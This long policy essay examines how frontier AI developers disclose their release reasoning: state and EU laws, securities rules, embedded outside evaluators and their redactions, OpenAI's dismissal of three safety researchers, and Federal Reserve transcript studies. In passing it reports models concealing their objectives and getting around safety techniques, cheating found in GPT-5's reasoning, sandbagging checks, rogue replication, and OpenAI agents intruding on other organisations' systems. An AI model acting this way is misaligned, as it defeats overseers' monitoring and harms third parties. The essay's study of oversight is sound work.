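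The code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses to sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act in some other way. As adopted in 2024, the act allowed the European Commission to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

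New York's RAISE Act is not yet in effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments in March 2026. She had objected to broad obligations without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk says that from 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow frameworks, file disclosures and report safety incidents.

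The amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But New York is also creating an office that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex by requiring developers to define their conditions precisely before a release.

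### Half-truths to investors

Securities law covers many statements that the AI laws don't. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits half-truths, meaning statements that are accurate but misleading because they leave out a material fact. It applies to private share sales as well as public ones. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this part of the rule does not cover pure silence. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert, but not by saying nothing.

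Larch would be telling investors a half-truth if it said that its filter stopped 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks but didn't mention that its testers got past the filter in a third of attempts by rephrasing the requests. If Larch never mentioned the filter, Rule 10b-5 would probably not cover the omission, although separate rules require a prospectus to disclose material risks. In either case, the missing fact has to matter to a reasonable investor, so a danger to other people counts only if it could affect the value of the shares, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers.

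Warnings can mislead too. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Facebook over a warning that outsiders could misuse its users' data when, the shareholders alleged, the company already knew that outsiders had done so.

Anthropic made its prospectus public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that its section on risk factors runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls". Anthropic also said the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

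Two months earlier, in its August risk report, Anthropic had rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. Both accounts can be true, because the warnings in the prospectus describe what might happen, while the rating also reflects how likely it is. They differ mainly in emphasis. The risk of shareholder lawsuits gives a company a reason to stress the danger, but the company also needs regulators and customers to believe that the danger is under control.

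Anthropic admitted in both documents that it was uncertain about its assessments of its models. The prospectus also disclosed some problems that had already occurred, telling investors that the company's models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic's system cards had also described models breaking rules, so an investor would struggle to show that the company had hidden such behaviour.

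Even so, a company can list its risks thoroughly without giving its reasons for any particular release.

### Who must be told what

The table shows the position in December 2026 for a large developer whose models these rules cover.

| Audience | What the developer must provide | Source of the duty | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and a description of any redactions | SB 53 | In force, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
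| California's Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summaries of assessed risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | SB 53 | In force, with the same penalties |
| EU AI Office | A Model Report justifying why the risks are acceptable | Code of Practice under the AI Act | The code is voluntary, but the act is binding, with fines from August 2026 under its original timetable |
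| The public in the EU | In some cases, a summary of the framework and Model Report | Code of Practice | As above |
| New York regulators and the public | Filed disclosures, a published framework and incident reports | RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal officials who test models | Early access, if the developer agrees | Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary on paper, under an unpublished framework |
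| Investors | Any material fact needed to keep its statements from misleading them, and material risks in a prospectus | Federal securities law | In force, and both the SEC and investors can sue |

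## Outside evaluators with inside access, and the dismissals at OpenAI

Under the Californian and European rules, regulators receive documents that the public can't read. An outside evaluator can partly make up for this by reporting how well the internal and public accounts match, which doesn't require publishing secrets. Suppose an evaluator reads all of Larch's papers on its March release. It could report that the filter first appears as a reason three weeks after Larch fixed the launch date, without naming a customer or describing how the filter works. Readers would learn something important about Larch's reasons, but they would have to trust the evaluator and know what limits Larch had placed on it.

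### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

An evaluator can misread its own test results if it doesn't know how the developer built the model. If Larch had trained its model never to mention forbidden plans in its written reasoning, an evaluator would have learned very little from finding nothing suspicious there, and only Larch could have told the evaluator about that training.

METR addressed this problem when it evaluated GPT-5 before OpenAI released the model in August 2025. It asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. METR also used AI to review that reasoning. It found many cases of cheating and concluded, partly from this review, that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming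 on purpose.

METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. METR did its own testing but relied partly on the checklist to interpret the results. OpenAI had answered the checklist about itself, so that part of the conclusion was only as reliable as OpenAI's honesty and knowledge. A later investigator could check these specific written answers against the company's records, which is an advantage over a press release.

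The public could not read the answers in full. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Sato, writing for METR, listed what METR had redacted: details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so the interim report arrived early enough to influence the decision, but METR's conclusions about risk don't show whether it did.

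OpenAI kept considerable control over what METR published about later models. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR exercise, in which Anthropic, Google and Meta also took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers that earlier exercise, states at the top that METR noted every case in which redacted information was important to its conclusions. If readers see such a statement each time, they would notice if it were missing.

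### Redactions that mattered

METR also compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the company was less sure in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

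This difference in confidence is more serious than most because a doubled pace of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The private sentence doesn't prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but anyone who read only the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was that it hadn't.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR then examined the question itself, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR guessed that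 AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which on a simple reading means AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

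METR could say that the redactions in the February sabotage report hardly mattered. By November it had much deeper access, but the public could check less of its reasoning. Because METR wrote the verdict, the redactions clearly didn't hide a more alarming conclusion of its own. But METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

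### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. The four included Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

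| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope and questions | A standing role: checking safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment | A subject agreed with each group, such as one large training run for METR |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive material | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material |
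| Veto and delay | No veto over METR's findings | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Funding | METR takes no payment | METR and Transluce take no payment, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is public accountability for decisions that rest partly on information the company can't publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But a company with broad powers of redaction has less need of a veto, and for the November assessment Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR had started that work two months before the October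 announcement, so those terms may have narrowed since.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Transluce will review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests and can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also contrasted the programme with the promise. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

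Two of OpenAI's conditions particularly affect what outsiders can learn about its reasons for deploying models. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn of a worrying result about an unreleased model at the time. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If a manager told Apollo that the sales team had set a launch date, OpenAI could decline to confirm this. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of a safety report, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm what employees say about its motives.

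The comparison with Anthropic can obscure one strength of OpenAI's programme. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can complain to the committee about access. In 2023, OpenAI's directors depended on Altman and his staff for information about safety reviews, whereas some directors will now also receive an account from an outside evaluator.

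### Independence and authority

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't send its supervisors away. Gyges also considered METR too small for the job and too close to the people it was assessing. METR discloses that it works from a research centre where some employees of AI companies also have desks, and that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of such companies, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

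Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can't stop a release or demand a document. The charge that METR lacks independence is harder to fully support, because METR takes no money for this work, publicly called Anthropic's summary of a staff survey inaccurate, and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. Those criticisms did Anthropic little harm, though. A better test of METR's independence would be whether it would publish a finding that might end its access.

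An evaluator also needs a definite claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She thought the field could not develop safety standards if it had to rely on the opaque judgement of experts. By this argument, even an honest evaluator is a poor substitute for published evidence, because other researchers can't find the evaluator's mistakes.

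### Evidence about why executives decided

Evaluators are best at checking claims against records. They can establish whether a score in a system card matches the test log, whether a filter was running on a particular date, or whether a company was less certain in private than in public. The August comparison shows that these checks can reveal a lot even when most of the private text stays private.

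Outside evaluators have a much harder time establishing why executives released a model. None of the subjects that OpenAI and its assessors agreed on concerns the reasons for a release, and METR's assessment at Anthropic was about the speed of research. Someone with employee-like access before a release could go further by reading dated drafts and noting when each reason first appeared, much as the plaintiffs did in the census case. This might reveal a safety argument that staff wrote after the executives had decided. But executives can settle a launch date in an unrecorded conversation, and someone hired for skill in testing models may have no experience of investigating motives.

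### The three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI's AI agents had intruded on other organisations' computer systems several times that year, most prominently in the July hack of Hugging Face.

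*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the *Journal* the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The researchers denied this in an open letter on 8 October. The next day OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It still did not specify what the researchers had shared.

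The researchers described work that OpenAI had wanted them to do. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he received no further details. Nolan adds that Korbak said he was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, for which METR and another group, Redwood Research, had only six days of access. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

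These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Korbak and Balesni don't deny communicating with outsiders, but they dispute that doing so broke the rules. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help an attacker, but someone investigating a hack would also want them. OpenAI might therefore have had a real security concern even though Korbak had a good reason to share the information.

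OpenAI gave the same explanation before and after the letter, so it doesn't look like a reason the company found later to answer its critics. It could still be a pretext if OpenAI enforced the policy only because it disliked what these researchers were doing. One test would be how the company had treated employees who shared similar details with a supplier or commercial partner. OpenAI also gave one reason for all three dismissals, but Korbak and Balesni describe different work, and the reason may fit one case better than the other. Balesni's belief about the company's motive is weaker evidence than Korbak's report of what OpenAI told him, because Balesni took no part in the decision.

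Neither side has published the messages, the instructions Korbak received as METR's contact, or the findings of OpenAI's investigation. It would also help to know when the investigation began, since METR published a detailed report on the hack in late August. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but it now has an agreement with OpenAI to protect.

The dismissals may have made OpenAI's staff more cautious, whatever the company's motive was. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the three as writing that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been integral to working there. The three have an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable, especially because whistleblower law generally doesn't protect disclosures to private groups such as METR. The assessors who entered OpenAI after the November announcement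 had clearer rules about conversations with employees. Those rules might reassure staff, or remind them that the company was paying attention to what they said.

### Questions from legislators

Legislators don't need a company's agreement to ask about its reasons, and they can publish the answers. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote after the dismissals that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to send it "a demand for transparency". But a single member of Congress can't issue a subpoena, so a company can answer such a demand selectively or ignore it.

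A British parliamentary committee had little more success with Anthropic. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to ask about the basis for the redactions in METR's assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted material, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". She didn't mention the option of letting a few legislators read the evidence in confidence, and the danger of helping competitors is a much weaker reason to refuse that than to keep the evidence from the public.

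METR therefore couldn't publish the evidence it had seen, and the committee could have questioned Anthropic in public, but without seeing that evidence. An official with legal powers can avoid both problems. The week the dismissals became public, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models. If the disputed messages to METR were about the Hugging Face hack, he may be able to obtain them even if OpenAI, METR and the researchers don't agree to it.

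## Whether disclosure changes deliberation, from Federal Reserve transcripts

Anthropic told the British committee that competitors could use the evidence it was withholding. Companies and governments also have an older argument for privacy, which applies even if no competitor wants the records. People who expect outsiders to read their words may speak less frankly, write less down or hold the real discussion elsewhere. If so, opening the records would make decisions worse and teach outsiders little. The deliberative process privilege rests on this belief. The US Federal Reserve accidentally created a way to test it, and Meade and Stasavage (2008) were the first to do so, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*.

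### Candour and hypocrisy

James Madison thought secrecy had been critical to the success of the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, because delegates would have been slower to give their true opinions in public. Meade and Stasavage compare this with a 1993 statement to Congress by Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, that the Fed's rate-setting committee could not work well if members feared publication of their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

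At Larch, an engineer might suspect, without proof, that the filter is weaker in languages other than English. The engineer might mention this in a private meeting, and a colleague might run a test. If the public could later read the transcript, the engineer might wait for proof before speaking up, and Larch might release the model in the meantime.

The best-known argument on the other side is what the political theorist Jon Elster called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Someone who speaks in public can't easily say "this would make me richer", so even a selfish speaker has to appeal to the common good. The speaker then has to stay consistent with that appeal. They may also have to accept a less profitable proposal, because a perfect match between principle and self-interest looks suspicious. Suppose Larch's head of sales wants an early release to earn a bonus, but argues that defenders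 need the model. If a colleague suggests giving it only to defenders at first, the head of sales will find it hard to object.

Elster's argument holds even if no one is sincere, so it doesn't rule out pretexts. In the census case, officials looked for a respectable reason because they needed one. Economists add that people prepare better when they expect others to judge their work, a simpler benefit they call the discipline effect.

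After studying Belgium's negotiations over state reform in 2010 and 2011, Pitseys argues in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity* that evidence that publicity does some harm would not settle whether meetings should be public, because closed meetings have drawbacks too.

### The transcripts nobody knew about

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has 19 members, made up of seven governors based in Washington and 12 presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks. Only 12 members vote at a time, but all join the discussion. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did reuse the tapes, but they kept typed transcripts.

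Most members learned this on a conference call on 15 October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to new meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said when they expected publication. The change came as a surprise, and the committee had not chosen it to improve its discussions. But it affected every member at once, so other changes around 1993 could also explain any difference in what members said.

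### Less open disagreement

Greenspan proposed a policy at each meeting before the other members gave their views. Meade and Stasavage recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with him between 1989 and 1997. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even when the researchers controlled for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. The researchers found no effect on votes, which fits their explanation because the Fed had published votes all along.

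Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, used data Meade (2005) compiled to count dissents by voting members before and after 1993, excluding that year. The committee held 32 meetings in each period.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinions counted | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced dissents | 48 | 27 |
| Voiced dissents by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Members who voiced dissent but voted with Greenspan | 27 | 16 |
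| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |

In these raw counts, dissenting votes fell by 63%, more than voiced dissents did. Votes were already public, so publishing transcripts would not directly discourage dissenting ones. Meade and Stasavage's statistical controls may account for the difference, but the counts suggest that something else, such as a more dominant chair, also made the committee more united.

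Another explanation, from Swank and colleagues, is that members moved their arguments to private "pre-meetings", as Greenspan had predicted in 1993. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that Greenspan visited the governors individually before meetings to explain his views. Greenspan later used a board meeting the day before for this, which Meyer called "a much truer give-and-take" than the official one. Calomiris (2020) also believes that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. Governors cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, but only 4 of the 76 from 1994 to 2013.

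This evidence fits the theory but doesn't show when the practice began. Meyer joined after the change, so he could not compare the two periods from experience. If pre-meetings did replace open debate, they may have done more harm than a closed meeting would. In Swank and colleagues' mathematical model, a pre-meeting of the whole committee leads to the same decisions as a closed meeting, but a pre-meeting of only some members can settle the matter with less information. The governors' discussions were of the second kind, since the regional presidents did not attend. In the model, citizens also have reason to distrust secrecy, because members of a closed committee may choose a worse policy to look united and competent.

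### New members and veterans

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, addressed the problem that other things changed around 1993 by comparing members with each other. They reasoned that newcomers would respond more strongly to publicity, because outsiders had not yet formed an opinion of them. For each member at each meeting they estimated:

speech = member's usual level + meeting's average + (η × experience) + (φ × experience, after October 1993 only) + error

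"Speech" is a measure such as the number of questions the member asked, and "experience" is the member's years in the Federal Reserve system. The first two terms control for lasting differences between members and for anything that affected the whole meeting, such as a recession. The coefficient η is the ordinary effect of experience, and φ is the change in that effect after October 1993.

For the count of numbers that members cited when discussing the economy, φ was −0.21. A newcomer's count therefore rose by about four more than that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience, a difference of roughly half the average count before the change.

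The researchers analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented views on the economy that they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, they responded to Greenspan's policy proposal. The researchers measured what members talked about with a computer model that sorts words into topics. The table shows how newcomers changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before the change in disclosure.

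| Part of the meeting | Measure | Relative change for newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economy | Numbers cited | +48% |
| Economy | Share of time on data | +24% |
| Economy | Similarity to colleagues' topics | −1% to −7%, depending on the method |
| Policy | Statements made | −34% |
| Policy | Questions asked | −52% |
| Policy | Numbers cited | +78% |
| Policy | Estimated chance of not dissenting | +3.5% |

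Newcomers brought more data and covered more topics in the prepared discussion, which fits the discipline effect. In the policy discussion, they asked fewer questions and stayed closer to their colleagues' views, which is consistent with the candour argument.

The evidence of better preparation is weaker than it looks. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found an effect of almost the same size on numbers cited in the economic discussion, though it was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. This check casts less doubt on the other two results on data and numbers, since both pointed the opposite way in the 1990 test. But citing more figures doesn't necessarily show a better understanding of the economy, since a nervous newcomer might recite them to look well informed.

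### Whether the decisions got better

Both main studies describe more scripted meetings after 1993, with less back-and-forth, but they differ on dissent. Meade and Stasavage found that members in general challenged Greenspan less. Hansen and colleagues found no significant change in the average member's estimated chance of dissenting, only a fall among newcomers relative to veterans. They estimated that chance from the topics each member discussed. When they used Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded record of dissent instead, they again found a relative fall among newcomers, but it was not statistically significant.

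The studies also disagree about the overall effect. Meade and Stasavage thought publicity had hindered free discussion and might have let Greenspan's views dominate. They measured only disagreement, so they could not have detected better preparation. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the harms, because newcomers became more influential. They measured a member's influence by how closely other members' later topics followed that member's. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans', depending on the method. But Greenspan could have taken up a newcomer's topic without learning anything from it. The researchers also acknowledge that their finding does not show that monetary policy improved.

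Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to measure the quality of members' recommendations directly, using records from 1970 to 2008 and a statistical model of how members respond to private information and concern for their reputations. They estimated that publicity reduced dissent on average but raised the overall chance that a member recommended the right policy. It improved recommendations in recessions and worsened them in booms, and the committee faced recessions more often. The overall improvement came mainly from members suppressing their own policy biases to appear competent and unbiased, which is close to what Elster predicted. The result depends heavily on the model, because nobody can observe which policy was right.

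The candour argument is therefore partly correct. Publicity probably made at least some committee members less willing to disagree and ask questions, but researchers have not shown that it made their decisions worse. The Fed's records also can't show whether publicity would lead people to write less down, because staff taped the meetings whatever the members preferred.

### What carries over to an AI company

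In a company's release meeting, as at the Fed, a few experts weigh uncertain evidence, one person has much more power than the rest, and junior people have the most to lose by looking foolish. A drop in questions could be especially harmful in a release meeting. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, some testers could say only that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and more questions might have revealed why.

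A company could move its real discussions out of recorded meetings more easily than the Fed could. The Fed largely follows a federal open-meetings law, which discourages the whole committee from settling policy informally, whereas executives can choose a launch date in a private conversation.

Federal Reserve committee members risked embarrassment, whereas a company's staff may create evidence for a lawsuit. The legal risk would probably make staff more guarded, but they already face it, so a new disclosure rule might change less than companies fear. Meta's head of child safety policy still wrote a blunt objection to romantic chatbots a month after New Mexico had sued the company over children's safety. But outsiders can't know how many warnings other employees decided not to write.

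Old discussions of interest rates are mostly harmless, but an AI company's records may contain trade secrets and dangerous technical details. Delaying publication works better for the trade secrets, because a training method may have little commercial value after five years, while instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could still help a terrorist. The company would have to remove such dangerous details permanently.

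The Fed also exercises power that Congress gave it, so citizens have a strong claim to know how its officials use that power. An AI company has no public mandate, so outsiders' claim to its records depends on the risks it imposes on them. Those risks are a good reason to demand the company's evidence and reasoning about danger, but not every word its executives say about prices or hiring.

### Delay, confidential review and published reasons

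| Design | What the public gets | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed release | The record itself, years later | It comes too late to affect the release, and staff may still hold back |
| Confidential review | A reviewer's judgement of whether the record supports the public account | The public has to trust the reviewer and can't check the evidence |
| Reasons without transcripts | The company's explanation at the time of release | Nobody outside can tell whether those reasons drove the decision |

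The Fed's five-year delay didn't prevent the drop in dissent. Five years is also a long time in AI. With the same delay, the public would learn in late 2031 how Anthropic decided to release Claude Fable 5.2, though the record could still help historians and lawmakers. A longer delay would probably reduce a company's legal risk, but people with a good claim might learn of it after the deadline for suing.

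The Bank of England's rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting, and on the second day members mostly read out prepared explanations of their positions. After a review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, the Bank decided to publish transcripts of the second day only, from March 2015, according to the LSE. The Independent reported that the Bank would publish them after eight years and had previously destroyed its recordings shortly after each meeting. Hansen and colleagues support this division. They found signs of preparation in prepared remarks and signs of conformity when members had to react to the chair.

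Central bankers still disagree about how much to disclose. Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, has sharply shortened its post-meeting statement, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Warsh's gamble*. In October, Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, called for the Fed to publish its transcripts sooner, Koroes (2026) reports in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*.

Larch could copy the Bank by publishing its testing team's written recommendation after a delay and keeping the executives' debate private. That would protect engineers who raise half-formed doubts. But it would also help hide a pretext, because a formal document can look genuine, as the Justice Department's letter did in the census case until the emails came out.

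A confidential reviewer could read the informal material without exposing it to competitors or the press. The Fed studies don't show whether people also hold back when they expect only one confidential reader, but people might if they thought the reviewer's findings could reach their managers. A reviewer who depends on the company for access, as the current evaluators do, may hesitate to publish an accusation.

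Only publishing reasons takes the least effort and would probably do the least harm to frank discussion. It still has some of the effect Elster described, since a company that gives a reason in public has to act consistently with it at the next release. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the published reasons match the internal ones, so it would work better together with confidential review. Larch would publish its reasons on the day of release, and a reviewer would later compare them with drafts and messages from before the release. Staff could defeat the comparison by writing nothing down, so Larch would also need a rule that each team records a dated recommendation before the executives set the launch date.
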